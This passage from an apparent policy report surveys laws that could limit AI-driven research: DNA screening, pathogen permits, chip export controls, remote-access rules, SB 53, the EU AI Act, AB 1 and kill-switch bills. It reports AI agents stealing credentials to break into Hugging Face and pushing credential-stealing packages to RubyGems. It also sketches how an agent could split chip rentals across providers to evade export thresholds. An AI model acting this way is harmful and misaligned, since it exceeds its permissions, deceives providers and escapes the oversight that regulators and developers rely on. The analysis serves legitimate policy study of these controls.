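| US, federal | National policy for recipients of federal life-science funding | Issued; phases in until October 2027 |
| California | AB 1864, for suppliers and equipment makers | Enacted; in force from January 2027 at the earliest |
| EU | Proposed Biotech Act | Not law; national rules differ or do not exist |
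| UK | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Voluntary |

So almost no supplier in these places yet has a general legal duty to screen DNA orders, although many do it voluntarily.

The policy that the White House issued on November 5 will be the most important change. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes it in detail. Recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA in the laboratory) from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. If a researcher breaks the rules, the whole institution can lose its federal funding for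 up to five years.

Under a new US policy on synthetic DNA, new benchtop synthesisers must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This suits automated laboratories well, because an agent can submit a job at any hour and get an immediate answer. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that the policy does not cover machines already in use, though it encourages manufacturers to buy them back. 王 also relays a *Science* report in which Esvelt said that a terrorist could still order many short pieces of DNA from different suppliers and join them. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get the money to carry out its role.

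The largest gap is private research. A biotech company without federal grants, or its AI agents, can buy from a supplier that screens nobody. NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to combine two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers all suppliers. Major US synthesis companies support a law that broad, which makes commercial sense because suppliers that screen now compete with others that save money by not screening.

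California's law also covers sales to private buyers. It became law on September 30, according to CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026). The California Senate Committee on Health's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026) describes the version the legislature considered in May, which would have barred suppliers and equipment makers from selling in the state unless they followed the 2024 federal framework, with a civil penalty of up to $1,000. The federal government has since replaced that framework. The final law seems to avoid this problem, since GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026) describes it as relying more broadly on federal law, regulations or guidance. If the penalty is still $1,000, violating the law would threaten a large supplier's reputation more than its finances.

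In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would control a list of sensitive products and sequences. Health ministers had held only a first policy debate on it by June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. The EU's Economic and Social Committee wants to go further and license the people who may receive such products, much as governments control the ingredients of illegal drugs, according to an opinion published by the Council of the EU. Under the Committee's proposal, an organisation using an AI agent would need a licence before the agent could order anything on the list.

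Britain may also make screening a legal duty. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that amending existing laws to require it was one option ministers were considering.

### Permits for pathogens and drugs

The rules on handling the most dangerous organisms are much older and clearly binding. In the United States, the main rules are those of the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers pathogens and toxins such as Ebola virus, anthrax and ricin. According to Legis1 (2026), a Congressional Research Service study found no other single federal law that enforces biosafety and biosecurity. The programme also covers DNA or RNA that could be used to produce certain complete viruses, so an AI agent can't avoid the rules by ordering the genome of one of these viruses instead of the virus itself.

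A laboratory must register before it possesses a listed agent. The FBI checks everyone who will have access, and the approval lasts up to three years. The laboratory must also appoint a Responsible Official, who must be physically present at the site and able to respond to accidents there. The regulations expressly rule out meeting this requirement by telephone or video.

The US select agent regulations define access as the ability to carry, use or manipulate a listed pathogen or toxin, or to gain possession of it. Regulators wrote this definition with people at a laboratory bench in mind. An engineer in another city who steers a robot arm over a dish of anthrax can arguably manipulate the anthrax, and would then need FBI approval. The FBI cannot check an AI agent's background, so the sensible reading is probably that anyone able to direct the AI agent's work needs approval.

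Britain requires laboratories to notify the Home Secretary before they keep or use listed pathogens, and the police can demand the names of everyone with access. EU rules on genetically modified microorganisms require many laboratories to tell the authorities who is responsible for supervision and safety, and what training those people have.

Drug permits similarly depend on a person's qualifications. A US researcher who wants to study a Schedule I drug, such as heroin or LSD, must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and normally submits a research protocol and a curriculum vitae, both of which health officials review. Employees can then work under the registration, and a robot can measure out the doses. But the registration covers only a particular location, so an AI agent can't send the work to another laboratory unless that laboratory has its own registration.

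### Laboratories without people at the bench

Some companies run laboratories that customers operate over the internet by sending instructions to robots, which mix the liquids, incubate the samples and return the data. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had used such a laboratory to test about 36,000 mixtures for making proteins outside living cells, and had cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. Staff still prepared and loaded the materials.

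These laboratories identify their customers through contracts, payment details and the account that submits the work. Many also review the materials a customer wants to use. These checks are mostly company policy, since no US, EU or British law appears to require a laboratory to screen customers just because it is operated remotely. Monrad and his colleagues evidently see a weakness here, because Sentinel Bio's new programme will begin partly with contract research companies and automated laboratories.

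When several companies are involved, it can also be unclear who should check an experiment's purpose. If a remote laboratory buys DNA for a customer's experiment, the DNA supplier may see a respectable laboratory's name on the order and never learn who designed the sequence. An experiment run by an AI agent may involve the model's developer, the company that set the agent its task, the laboratory and the DNA supplier, and each could reasonably assume that another has checked the purpose. Requiring the laboratory to tell the supplier who the final customer is would solve most of this problem with little extra work.

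A company could lawfully build a fully automated laboratory for most of biology. An ordinary experiment with harmless bacteria and an unregulated enzyme may need a biosafety committee's approval at the start, but AI agents can then run it for months without a person doing the bench work. Work with select agents or Schedule I drugs requires people who can lose their permits or go to prison, and for select agents, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax, one of them must be on site.

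Even then, one qualified official costs little compared with the robots. Automated research loses more time whenever an AI agent changes direction. A laboratory has to amend its registration before it adds a new select agent, and it needs separate government approval for certain experiments, such as making a listed pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors use against it. An AI agent might plan such an experiment and have the robots ready within an hour, but it would then have to wait for the government to decide.

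## Export controls and other limits on the supply of computing power

Autonomous AI research needs large numbers of advanced chips. Two US companies, Nvidia and AMD, design most of the best AI chips on the open market, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. The US government can therefore restrict buyers around the world by regulating a few suppliers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, writes and enforces the export controls.

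### How a chip export control works

An exporter first has to classify the item. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology, where advanced AI chips are coded 3A090 and computers containing them 4A090. Whether a chip belongs under 3A090 depends mainly on its speed.

If the chip is on the list, whether the sale needs a licence usually depends on the destination. A shipment to a German company normally doesn't need one, but a shipment to China does. Ownership matters too, so a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany also needs a licence. BIS publishes an Entity List of organisations, and exporters need licences to sell them many more products. It also restricts some uses, such as military ones, whoever the buyer is.

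The effect of a licence requirement depends on the policy for reviewing applications. Officials will almost certainly reject an application under a presumption of denial, but they may approve it with conditions under case-by-case review.

The controls also apply after a chip's first sale, so a Malaysian company needs a US licence to resell one to China. They cover many chips made outside the United States with American technology, which means Nvidia can't avoid them by shipping directly from Taiwan.

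### Calculating total processing performance

BIS measures a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP):

**TPP = dense operations per second, in trillions × bit length of each operation**

Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. "Dense" means the chip carries out every multiplication. Many AI chips can skip some multiplications by zero, and manufacturers often advertise the higher speed this allows, but the formula ignores it. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The main threshold is 4,800. A chip can reach it with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits, according to a technical note reprinted by GOMSA (2026), a Mexican customs firm.

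Nvidia's specifications for two of its chips give these results:

| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Against the 4,800 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1,979 trillion | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | More than three times over |
| H20 | 296 trillion | 296 × 8 = 2,368 | About half |

An exporter who used Nvidia's headline speed for the H200, 3,958 trillion operations, would get double the correct figure.

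A slower chip can still need a licence if it has a high performance density, meaning its TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak*, a chip with a TPP of at least 2,400 is on the list if its density is 1.6 or more, and one with a TPP of at least 1,600 is on the list if its density is 3.2 or more. The H20 has a density of about 2.9. It falls outside the first rule because its TPP is 32 points too low, and outside the second because its density is about 0.3 too low. Nvidia designed the H20 for China and deliberately kept it under these limits.

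The H20's fast memory makes it good at running models, and in April 2025 the US government told Nvidia directly that it would need a licence to sell the chip to China. The government began to allow sales again that summer.

### The rules from October 2022 to January 2026

The first major chip rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), cited China's use of civilian technology to modernise its armed forces. It covered chips that met the 4,800 threshold and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as its restricted chips but exchanged data more slowly. Chinese developers bought them legally for about a year.

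In October 2023, BIS replaced the original test with simpler criteria, set out in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Connection speed no longer mattered, so the H800 needed a licence, and Nvidia switched to the H20. In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and on more types of chipmaking equipment. These rules also make it harder for Chinese companies such as Huawei to produce their own AI chips in large numbers.

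The AI Diffusion Framework, issued in the last week of the Biden administration, went much further. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for about 18 close allies, and limited the total computing power most other countries could import. BIS gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of it. In May 2025, two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. BIS did not formally repeal it until November 2026, and a copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile checked that August still contained instructions for calculating a country's allocation.

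### What US companies may sell to China

Since January 2026, the US has reviewed applications to sell China chips about as powerful as Nvidia's H200 case by case. According to the Federal Register (2026), a chip qualifies for this review if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits, but the newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so an application to send it to China still faces a presumption of denial.

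The exporter must accept several conditions:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau stay at or below 50% of shipments for use in the United States.
- An independent US laboratory tests samples from each shipment before it leaves the country.
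- The buyer checks its own customers and prevents unauthorised remote use. The application must also list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

The volume limit is generous. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send up to half a million to China. The Trump administration also collects money from the trade through a 25% tariff on such chips when they enter the United States for testing.

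A Chinese company may find it easier to get the same chips in China than abroad. EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* explains that the relaxed policy applies to exports from the United States to users in China. Re-exports from other countries, and sales to Chinese companies' operations elsewhere, still face a presumption of denial. One possible reason is that officials can inspect shipments that pass through the United States.

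A case-by-case policy depends heavily on the officials who apply it. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Sales also depend on China's government, which has at times discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia chips.

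### Renting chips abroad

For years, a Chinese developer that couldn't import a chip could lawfully rent one in another country. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a BIS opinion of January 2009, which concluded that providing computing power over a network is not an export. No chip crosses a border, and the customer receives only results. BIS confirmed this view in 2014, well before large language models existed.

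BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed the gap on November 19, 2026. It requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. Because the rule regulates the transfer of the chips, BIS did not have to declare that renting out computing power is an export. The rule also covers later changes, so a data centre that bought its chips for European customers needs a licence if it starts serving a large Chinese one.

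Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP in total, at one data centre or at several that are networked to work as a unit. That allows at most 757 H200s. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, about 2.7 times the limit. The training took 2.79 million chip-hours, so DeepSeek could have finished it in roughly five months on 757 rented H200s, which calculate about as fast, without anyone needing a licence. The rule prevents frontier training runs on a single rented cluster but still allows a good deal of research.

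BIS also added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, are exempt from the data-centre rule. This exemption could be hard to enforce because the same chips can also train language models.

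Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence or face restrictions on future chip purchases. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the chip research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. The firm thinks Chinese laboratories may train more of their models in China and run them overseas.

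The new restriction does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, because BIS describes it as applying to overseas data centres and a sale of chips within the United States is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give BIS explicit authority over remote access, so it would not have to rely on regulating the hardware.

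### Whom a provider identifies when an agent opens the account

A limit on Chinese customers works only if cloud providers know who their customers are. In January 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed that US providers verify the identity of every foreign customer, much as banks do, and report those who train certain powerful models. Providers would have collected names, addresses, payment details and, for corporate customers, the identities of the people who own or control them. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the proposal. The November rule requires careful ownership checks, but only for advanced chips and their possible Chinese users.

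Suppose an AI agent working for a company in Hangzhou opens an account with a compute provider in Malaysia. The agent has no nationality, headquarters or parent company to check, so the provider has to identify instead the company that agreed to the contract and pays the bill, and then that company's ultimate owner. If the agent signs up through a subsidiary in Singapore, the provider must still trace the ownership back to Hangzhou.

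An agent could make evasion much easier. An agent working for a Chinese company might rent 600 H200s from each of five unconnected providers, giving the company 3,000 chips. If none of the providers had other Chinese customers, each would stay below 12 million TPP. Training one large model across five providers would be slow because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but research experiments are easier to divide because hundreds of small training runs can proceed separately. A person could also open five accounts, but an agent could manage fifty and move work to another provider whenever one asked questions.

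The hardest case is an agent that rents computing power without its developer's knowledge. If it used stolen credentials, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, the provider would identify the victim of the theft as the customer. US export law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, so a provider that ignored obvious warning signs could be liable, but one deceived by a competent agent might not be. Identity checks would work better if providers also asked who controls the agent and watched for unusual patterns of use.

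### Model weights and foreign researchers

A developer that cannot get enough chips to train a model could try to obtain the weights, or trained parameters, of an existing one. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. The AI Diffusion Framework contained the first US export control aimed at weights, under the code 4E091. BIS limited it to certain advanced models with unpublished weights. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives the threshold as more than 10^26 FLOP of training compute. It counts about two public models above that threshold in April 2025 and forecasts between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. A fixed threshold would therefore have covered many more models every year, including some far behind the frontier.

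The government never enforced the control, and Morrison Foerster note that the November rule removed it. A US company can now generally send a model's weights to a data centre in France without a licence. General restrictions, such as those on sanctioned countries and organisations on the Entity List, may still apply. For now, frontier developers protect their weights mainly through security and trade-secret law. They have strong commercial reasons to do so, but these protections may not be enough to stop a foreign intelligence service.

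Export law can also apply without anything leaving the country. If a US company shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in California, the law treats this as an export to the employee's home country, known as a deemed export. Controlled technology may include detailed designs for advanced chips, but it generally doesn't include ordinary training code or published research. In October 2023, BIS exempted deemed exports from its new licence requirement for advanced-chip technology and asked the public whether to keep the exemption. A Chinese researcher at a US laboratory can therefore usually work on the methods that matter most for recursive self-improvement.

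AI agents make the remaining rules harder to follow. An agent that searches all of a company's documents might put a controlled chip design into a summary for a colleague who isn't allowed to see it. Giving the agent access on a US server is not a deemed export, because the agent is not a foreign person, but giving the colleague the summary could be one. The company would need to apply each employee's restrictions to the agent's answers as well as to the original files.

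### How many chips reached China anyway

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time Huang had acknowledged that the company's advanced AI chips were smuggled to China.

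Senators asked particularly about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and that the company had not knowingly broken export controls. The Justice Department is also investigating. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, also blamed the government, asking why it had let Nvidia put security at risk, according to the opening statements in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

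The testimony gave no reliable total. SemiAnalysis says its data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China, according to AIAIAI.FYI. If each chip uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be roughly a million chips. An earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, was that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with 140,000 as the middle figure. The two estimates cover different periods and use different methods, and smugglers' records aren't public, so they can't be used to check either one. But either estimate would be enough chips for several large research clusters.

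Congress is considering stronger measures. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location. This would help find a chip that was sold to Malaysia and then moved to China, but not prevent a Chinese customer from using a chip in Malaysia over the internet. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block chip sales to China, much as it can with arms sales.

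### The forecast of a tenfold cost penalty

In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a CNAS report from March 2024, Scharre projected that by 2027 using chips that complied with the controls could make training about ten times as expensive. Chips improve every year, so a developer limited to an old generation pays increasingly more for the same calculation than one using new chips. Scharre assumed that the government would keep its performance threshold and that the controls would be as effective as possible.

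Neither assumption held. The government agreed to consider sales of the H200, which has almost seven times the TPP of the H20. Chinese developers also rented restricted chips abroad, bought smuggled ones, and used Chinese-made chips. Nvidia's B200 has about 15 times the TPP of the H20 but only 2.3 times that of the H200. These ratios compare speed per chip, not cost, and the slower chips are also cheaper. A developer that can get H200s in quantity probably faces a penalty well below tenfold, though no public study seems to have measured it.

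Scharre also expected that developers without access to better hardware could match a frontier model's abilities two to three years later, because improved training methods keep reducing the computing needed. Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by less than that, about seven months on average since 2023, as Epoch AI estimated in early 2026. The true gap may be larger, because the estimate compares public models and US developers have stronger unreleased ones. Scharre's forecast was about developers that were actually cut off from new chips, so this result doesn't refute it.

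Export controls may hold back original research in China more than the short lag between released models suggests, though the evidence is thin. A developer can follow others with modest computing power, because it can see which methods worked and may be able to distil the leading models. But finding new methods takes many failed experiments, and a shortage of chips limits how many a company can run. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

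Export controls do almost nothing to slow recursive self-improvement at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which can buy as many chips as they can afford. The controls may help these companies slightly by keeping foreign competitors from competing for the same chips.

### A moratorium on new data centres

A limit on construction would affect US developers directly. *Section by Section*, the summary of the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, describes a ban on building or upgrading AI data centres. The ban would last until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law that expressly ended it. That law would have to require government approval of AI products before release, protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, share the industry's wealth with the public, and let local people accept or reject each project. Congress could take years to agree on any one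 of these, so the ban might be permanent in practice.

It would cover any facility used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a term the summary does not define. It would also cover a facility with a peak load above 20 megawatts if it had high-performance server racks or liquid cooling. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 20 megawatts would supply about 13,000 chips, which is far fewer than a frontier developer's clusters contain but many times what most universities have.

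How quickly the ban would affect research depends partly on what "upgrading" covers. If developers could still put new chips into existing buildings, they could keep increasing their computing power for some time, limited by the electricity available at each site. If they could not, growth in computing power in the United States would stop almost immediately. The summary refers to upgrading "new" projects, which suggests that developers could still upgrade existing buildings, but a court would need the bill's full text to decide.

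Developers would also try to build elsewhere. Singapore paused approvals for new data centres in 2019, and much of the demand moved to Johor, across the border in Malaysia, before the pause ended in 2022. The US bill would make this harder by banning exports of advanced American chips to any country without comparable laws on AI safety, workers and the environment. Few countries, if any, have such laws today, so the ban could apply even to close allies such as Britain and Japan. It would be much broader than the AI Diffusion Framework.

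Even the strictest version of the moratorium would leave existing data centres running. A developer short of new chips could move some of its current ones from serving customers to research, so the moratorium might reduce public access to AI before it reduced research. Preventing that would require a separate cap on research compute.

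## Reporting, audits and emergency powers over models used inside companies

A government can't enforce a limit on AI research without knowing which models companies use for it. Anyone can examine a product on sale, but a developer can train a model and use thousands of copies in its own experiments without ever offering it to customers. Such a model can still speed up the development of the next one.

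Laws written for products often take effect only when a company sells or releases something. Under California's SB 53, for example, a developer must publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. It does not have to publish one for a model it uses only internally. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research institute LawAI, notes that the model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face was an internal one, which OpenAI said was "not intended for public release".

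### California's SB 53

Other parts of SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, do cover internal use. The law was complete by September 29, 2025, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), and took effect in January 2026. Under the law, as described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

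Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. It must cover risks from internal use, such as a model getting around human oversight, and explain how the developer reviews its assessments before using a model extensively in-house. Developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

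A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Faster AI research is not on this list, so a developer whose agents doubled its pace of progress would have nothing to report unless it connected the speed-up to one of these harms.

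LawAI points out that the summaries cover only the assessments a developer chooses to do, so a company can limit what the state learns by assessing its models less thoroughly. The summaries are confidential, and the law does not authorise the office to share them with other agencies.

The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model can count without injury, but only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and LawAI thinks a developer cannot judge that with confidence. An agent could escape its test environment and attack another company without clearly triggering the duty.

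Lawmakers weakened the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They removed independent audits planned to start in 2030, cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped a requirement to publish assessments of internal risks.

SB 53 gives officials no power to stop a company from using a model internally, though it can make the company's own promises binding. If a company promises in its framework not to use a risky model for research until it adds safeguards, breaking that promise violates the law. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A $1 million penalty is also small compared with the cost of leaving a large cluster idle.

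*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises SB 53 for lacking any emergency response. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, also supports the law as a way to gather evidence, but says California still has to respond to the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

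### The EU AI Act and its research exemptions

The EU sets a lower threshold. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then test and secure the model, reduce its risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, explains how to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

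These duties generally apply only once a developer has placed a model on the EU market, and the Act has two research exemptions. Article 2(6) excludes AI models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development work on a model before it reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

The exemptions do not help much with a model that a company also sells. If a developer runs its experiments with a model it also offers to European customers, the model is on the market and isn't solely for research. It is less clear how the rules apply to a model still in development. LawAI reports that some lawyers argue that a developer planning to sell such a model in the EU must comply from the start of development, and that only enforcement has to wait for the launch.

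On a literal reading, the Act probably doesn't cover a model that does AI research and is never sold. The preamble supports this reading by excluding models that a developer uses only for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to providing a product to others and do not affect people's rights. But a regulator could argue that an agent designing the training of the developer's next commercial model is essential to that product. No court seems to have ruled on this question.

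The definition of a serious incident is also a problem, because legislators wrote it for AI systems with a specific use. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Hugging Face break-in caused no physical damage, so it might not qualify. The Commission's guidelines and the code add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds a court.

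OpenAI did report the break-in to the AI Office. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on public sale during the incident, which strengthened the case for reporting it. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded the software library RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report that incident. LawAI fears that developers will also fail to report future incidents that involve only internal models.

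The Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk or to withdraw a model from the EU market. Withdrawal would cost the developer sales but would not stop it from running the model as a research agent on a server in California. The Commission therefore has more influence over a developer that wants European customers for its next model than over one that plans to use the model only internally.

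### New York, Illinois and outside checks in California

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, closely resembles SB 53. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes the same thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and large developers can face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As under SB 53, loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The state opened a registration portal in November. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which starts in 2027. Neither law appears to let the state halt a company's internal research.

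LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that California's SB 813 became law on September 9. It creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and a companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state register of AI auditors. Nine days later, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up both measures, as Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) announces. He also told them to consult experts on placing independent verifiers inside laboratories and requiring an emergency shut-off for frontier models.

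### AB 1 and evaluators inside the company

On December 7, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would turn several of these ideas into law. According to her summary of the bill, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), developers would have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release. They would also have to report critical safety incidents, including loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer, within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

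According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), AB 1 would also lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. A developer could then no longer exclude automated AI research from its assessments merely because nobody had yet been harmed.

The strictest duties would apply to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, whatever their revenue. This is a sensible change because a start-up with billions from investors and no product could run a huge internal research effort and still fall below SB 53's revenue threshold.

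The state would assign embedded evaluators to work inside these large developers, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants. They could see unreleased models, question engineers, and compare the company's reports with what its agents are doing. They should also be less dependent on the company than auditors it hired itself. But a frontier developer's agents take far more actions than people could review, so evaluators would have to rely heavily on samples and on the company's own monitoring.

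The emergency powers go further than anything in SB 53. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. If it suspended use, agents running on that model would lose access to their data, tools and compute all at once, but the research might not stop. When OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August, other models used most of the computing capacity this freed. A company whose second-best model was nearly as good might be delayed by only a few days.

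The assessment before internal use could also delay research, although the bill does not aim to limit it. A three-week assessment would delay each new model's start as a research agent by three weeks, but the company may lose almost no time if it can test the model while training finishes. The delay would also depend heavily on when internal use legally begins, because engineers may try out partly trained versions.

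AB 1's supporters include California's attorney general and the Speaker of the Assembly. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, strongly endorses it but expects lawmakers to fix technical problems in the text. Congress could override it. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would block for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but nobody had formally introduced it by early December. A second Californian bill, SB 27, would let the state limit research compute directly.

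### Two bills in Congress and a voluntary accord

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how well AI systems develop later AI models on their own. The office of Rep. George Whitesides announced the bill in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the month after the Hugging Face break-in. Under the bill, federal evaluators could request a company's internal figures, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review, and would test a model's research abilities before release.

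This would be useful because Anthropic and OpenAI currently measure automation differently and outsiders can't easily compare the results. But the power to request figures applies to companies that have voluntary testing agreements with the government, so a company without one might not have to provide the figures. The bill gives no agency the power to stop or delay research.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on July 23, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that could cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Developers would also have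 to report incidents and preserve the records.

It is less clear that the bill covers internal models. Lieu says it is partly meant to deal with "a deployed AI model" that goes rogue, but he also cites the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal test. Even if the bill does cover internal models, a shutdown order for a dangerous incident would be a poor way to control ordinary AI research, which can be fast without being an emergency.

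Lieu's office also says that Commerce officials had already shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over their hacking abilities, using an export law that was poorly suited to the purpose. Export law mainly governs access from abroad or by foreign nationals, so it seems a poor way to stop American employees from using a model on American servers. This is presumably why Lieu wants a separate power.

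President Trump has preferred voluntary commitments. On September 29 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks: companies should monitor their models, have an internal team test the controls, bring in an independent external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole arrangement.

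The accord applies during training as well as deployment, so its text covers internal models more clearly than the EU AI Act does. But it creates no new regulatory requirements and gives no regulator a way to inspect a model or switch it off. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. A company that publicly claimed to follow the accord but didn't might still face a consumer-protection suit, like the one California has brought over OpenAI's assurances about its tests.

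| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Covers models used only inside a company? | Can officials stop or delay their use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Yes | No, beyond enforcing the company's own framework |
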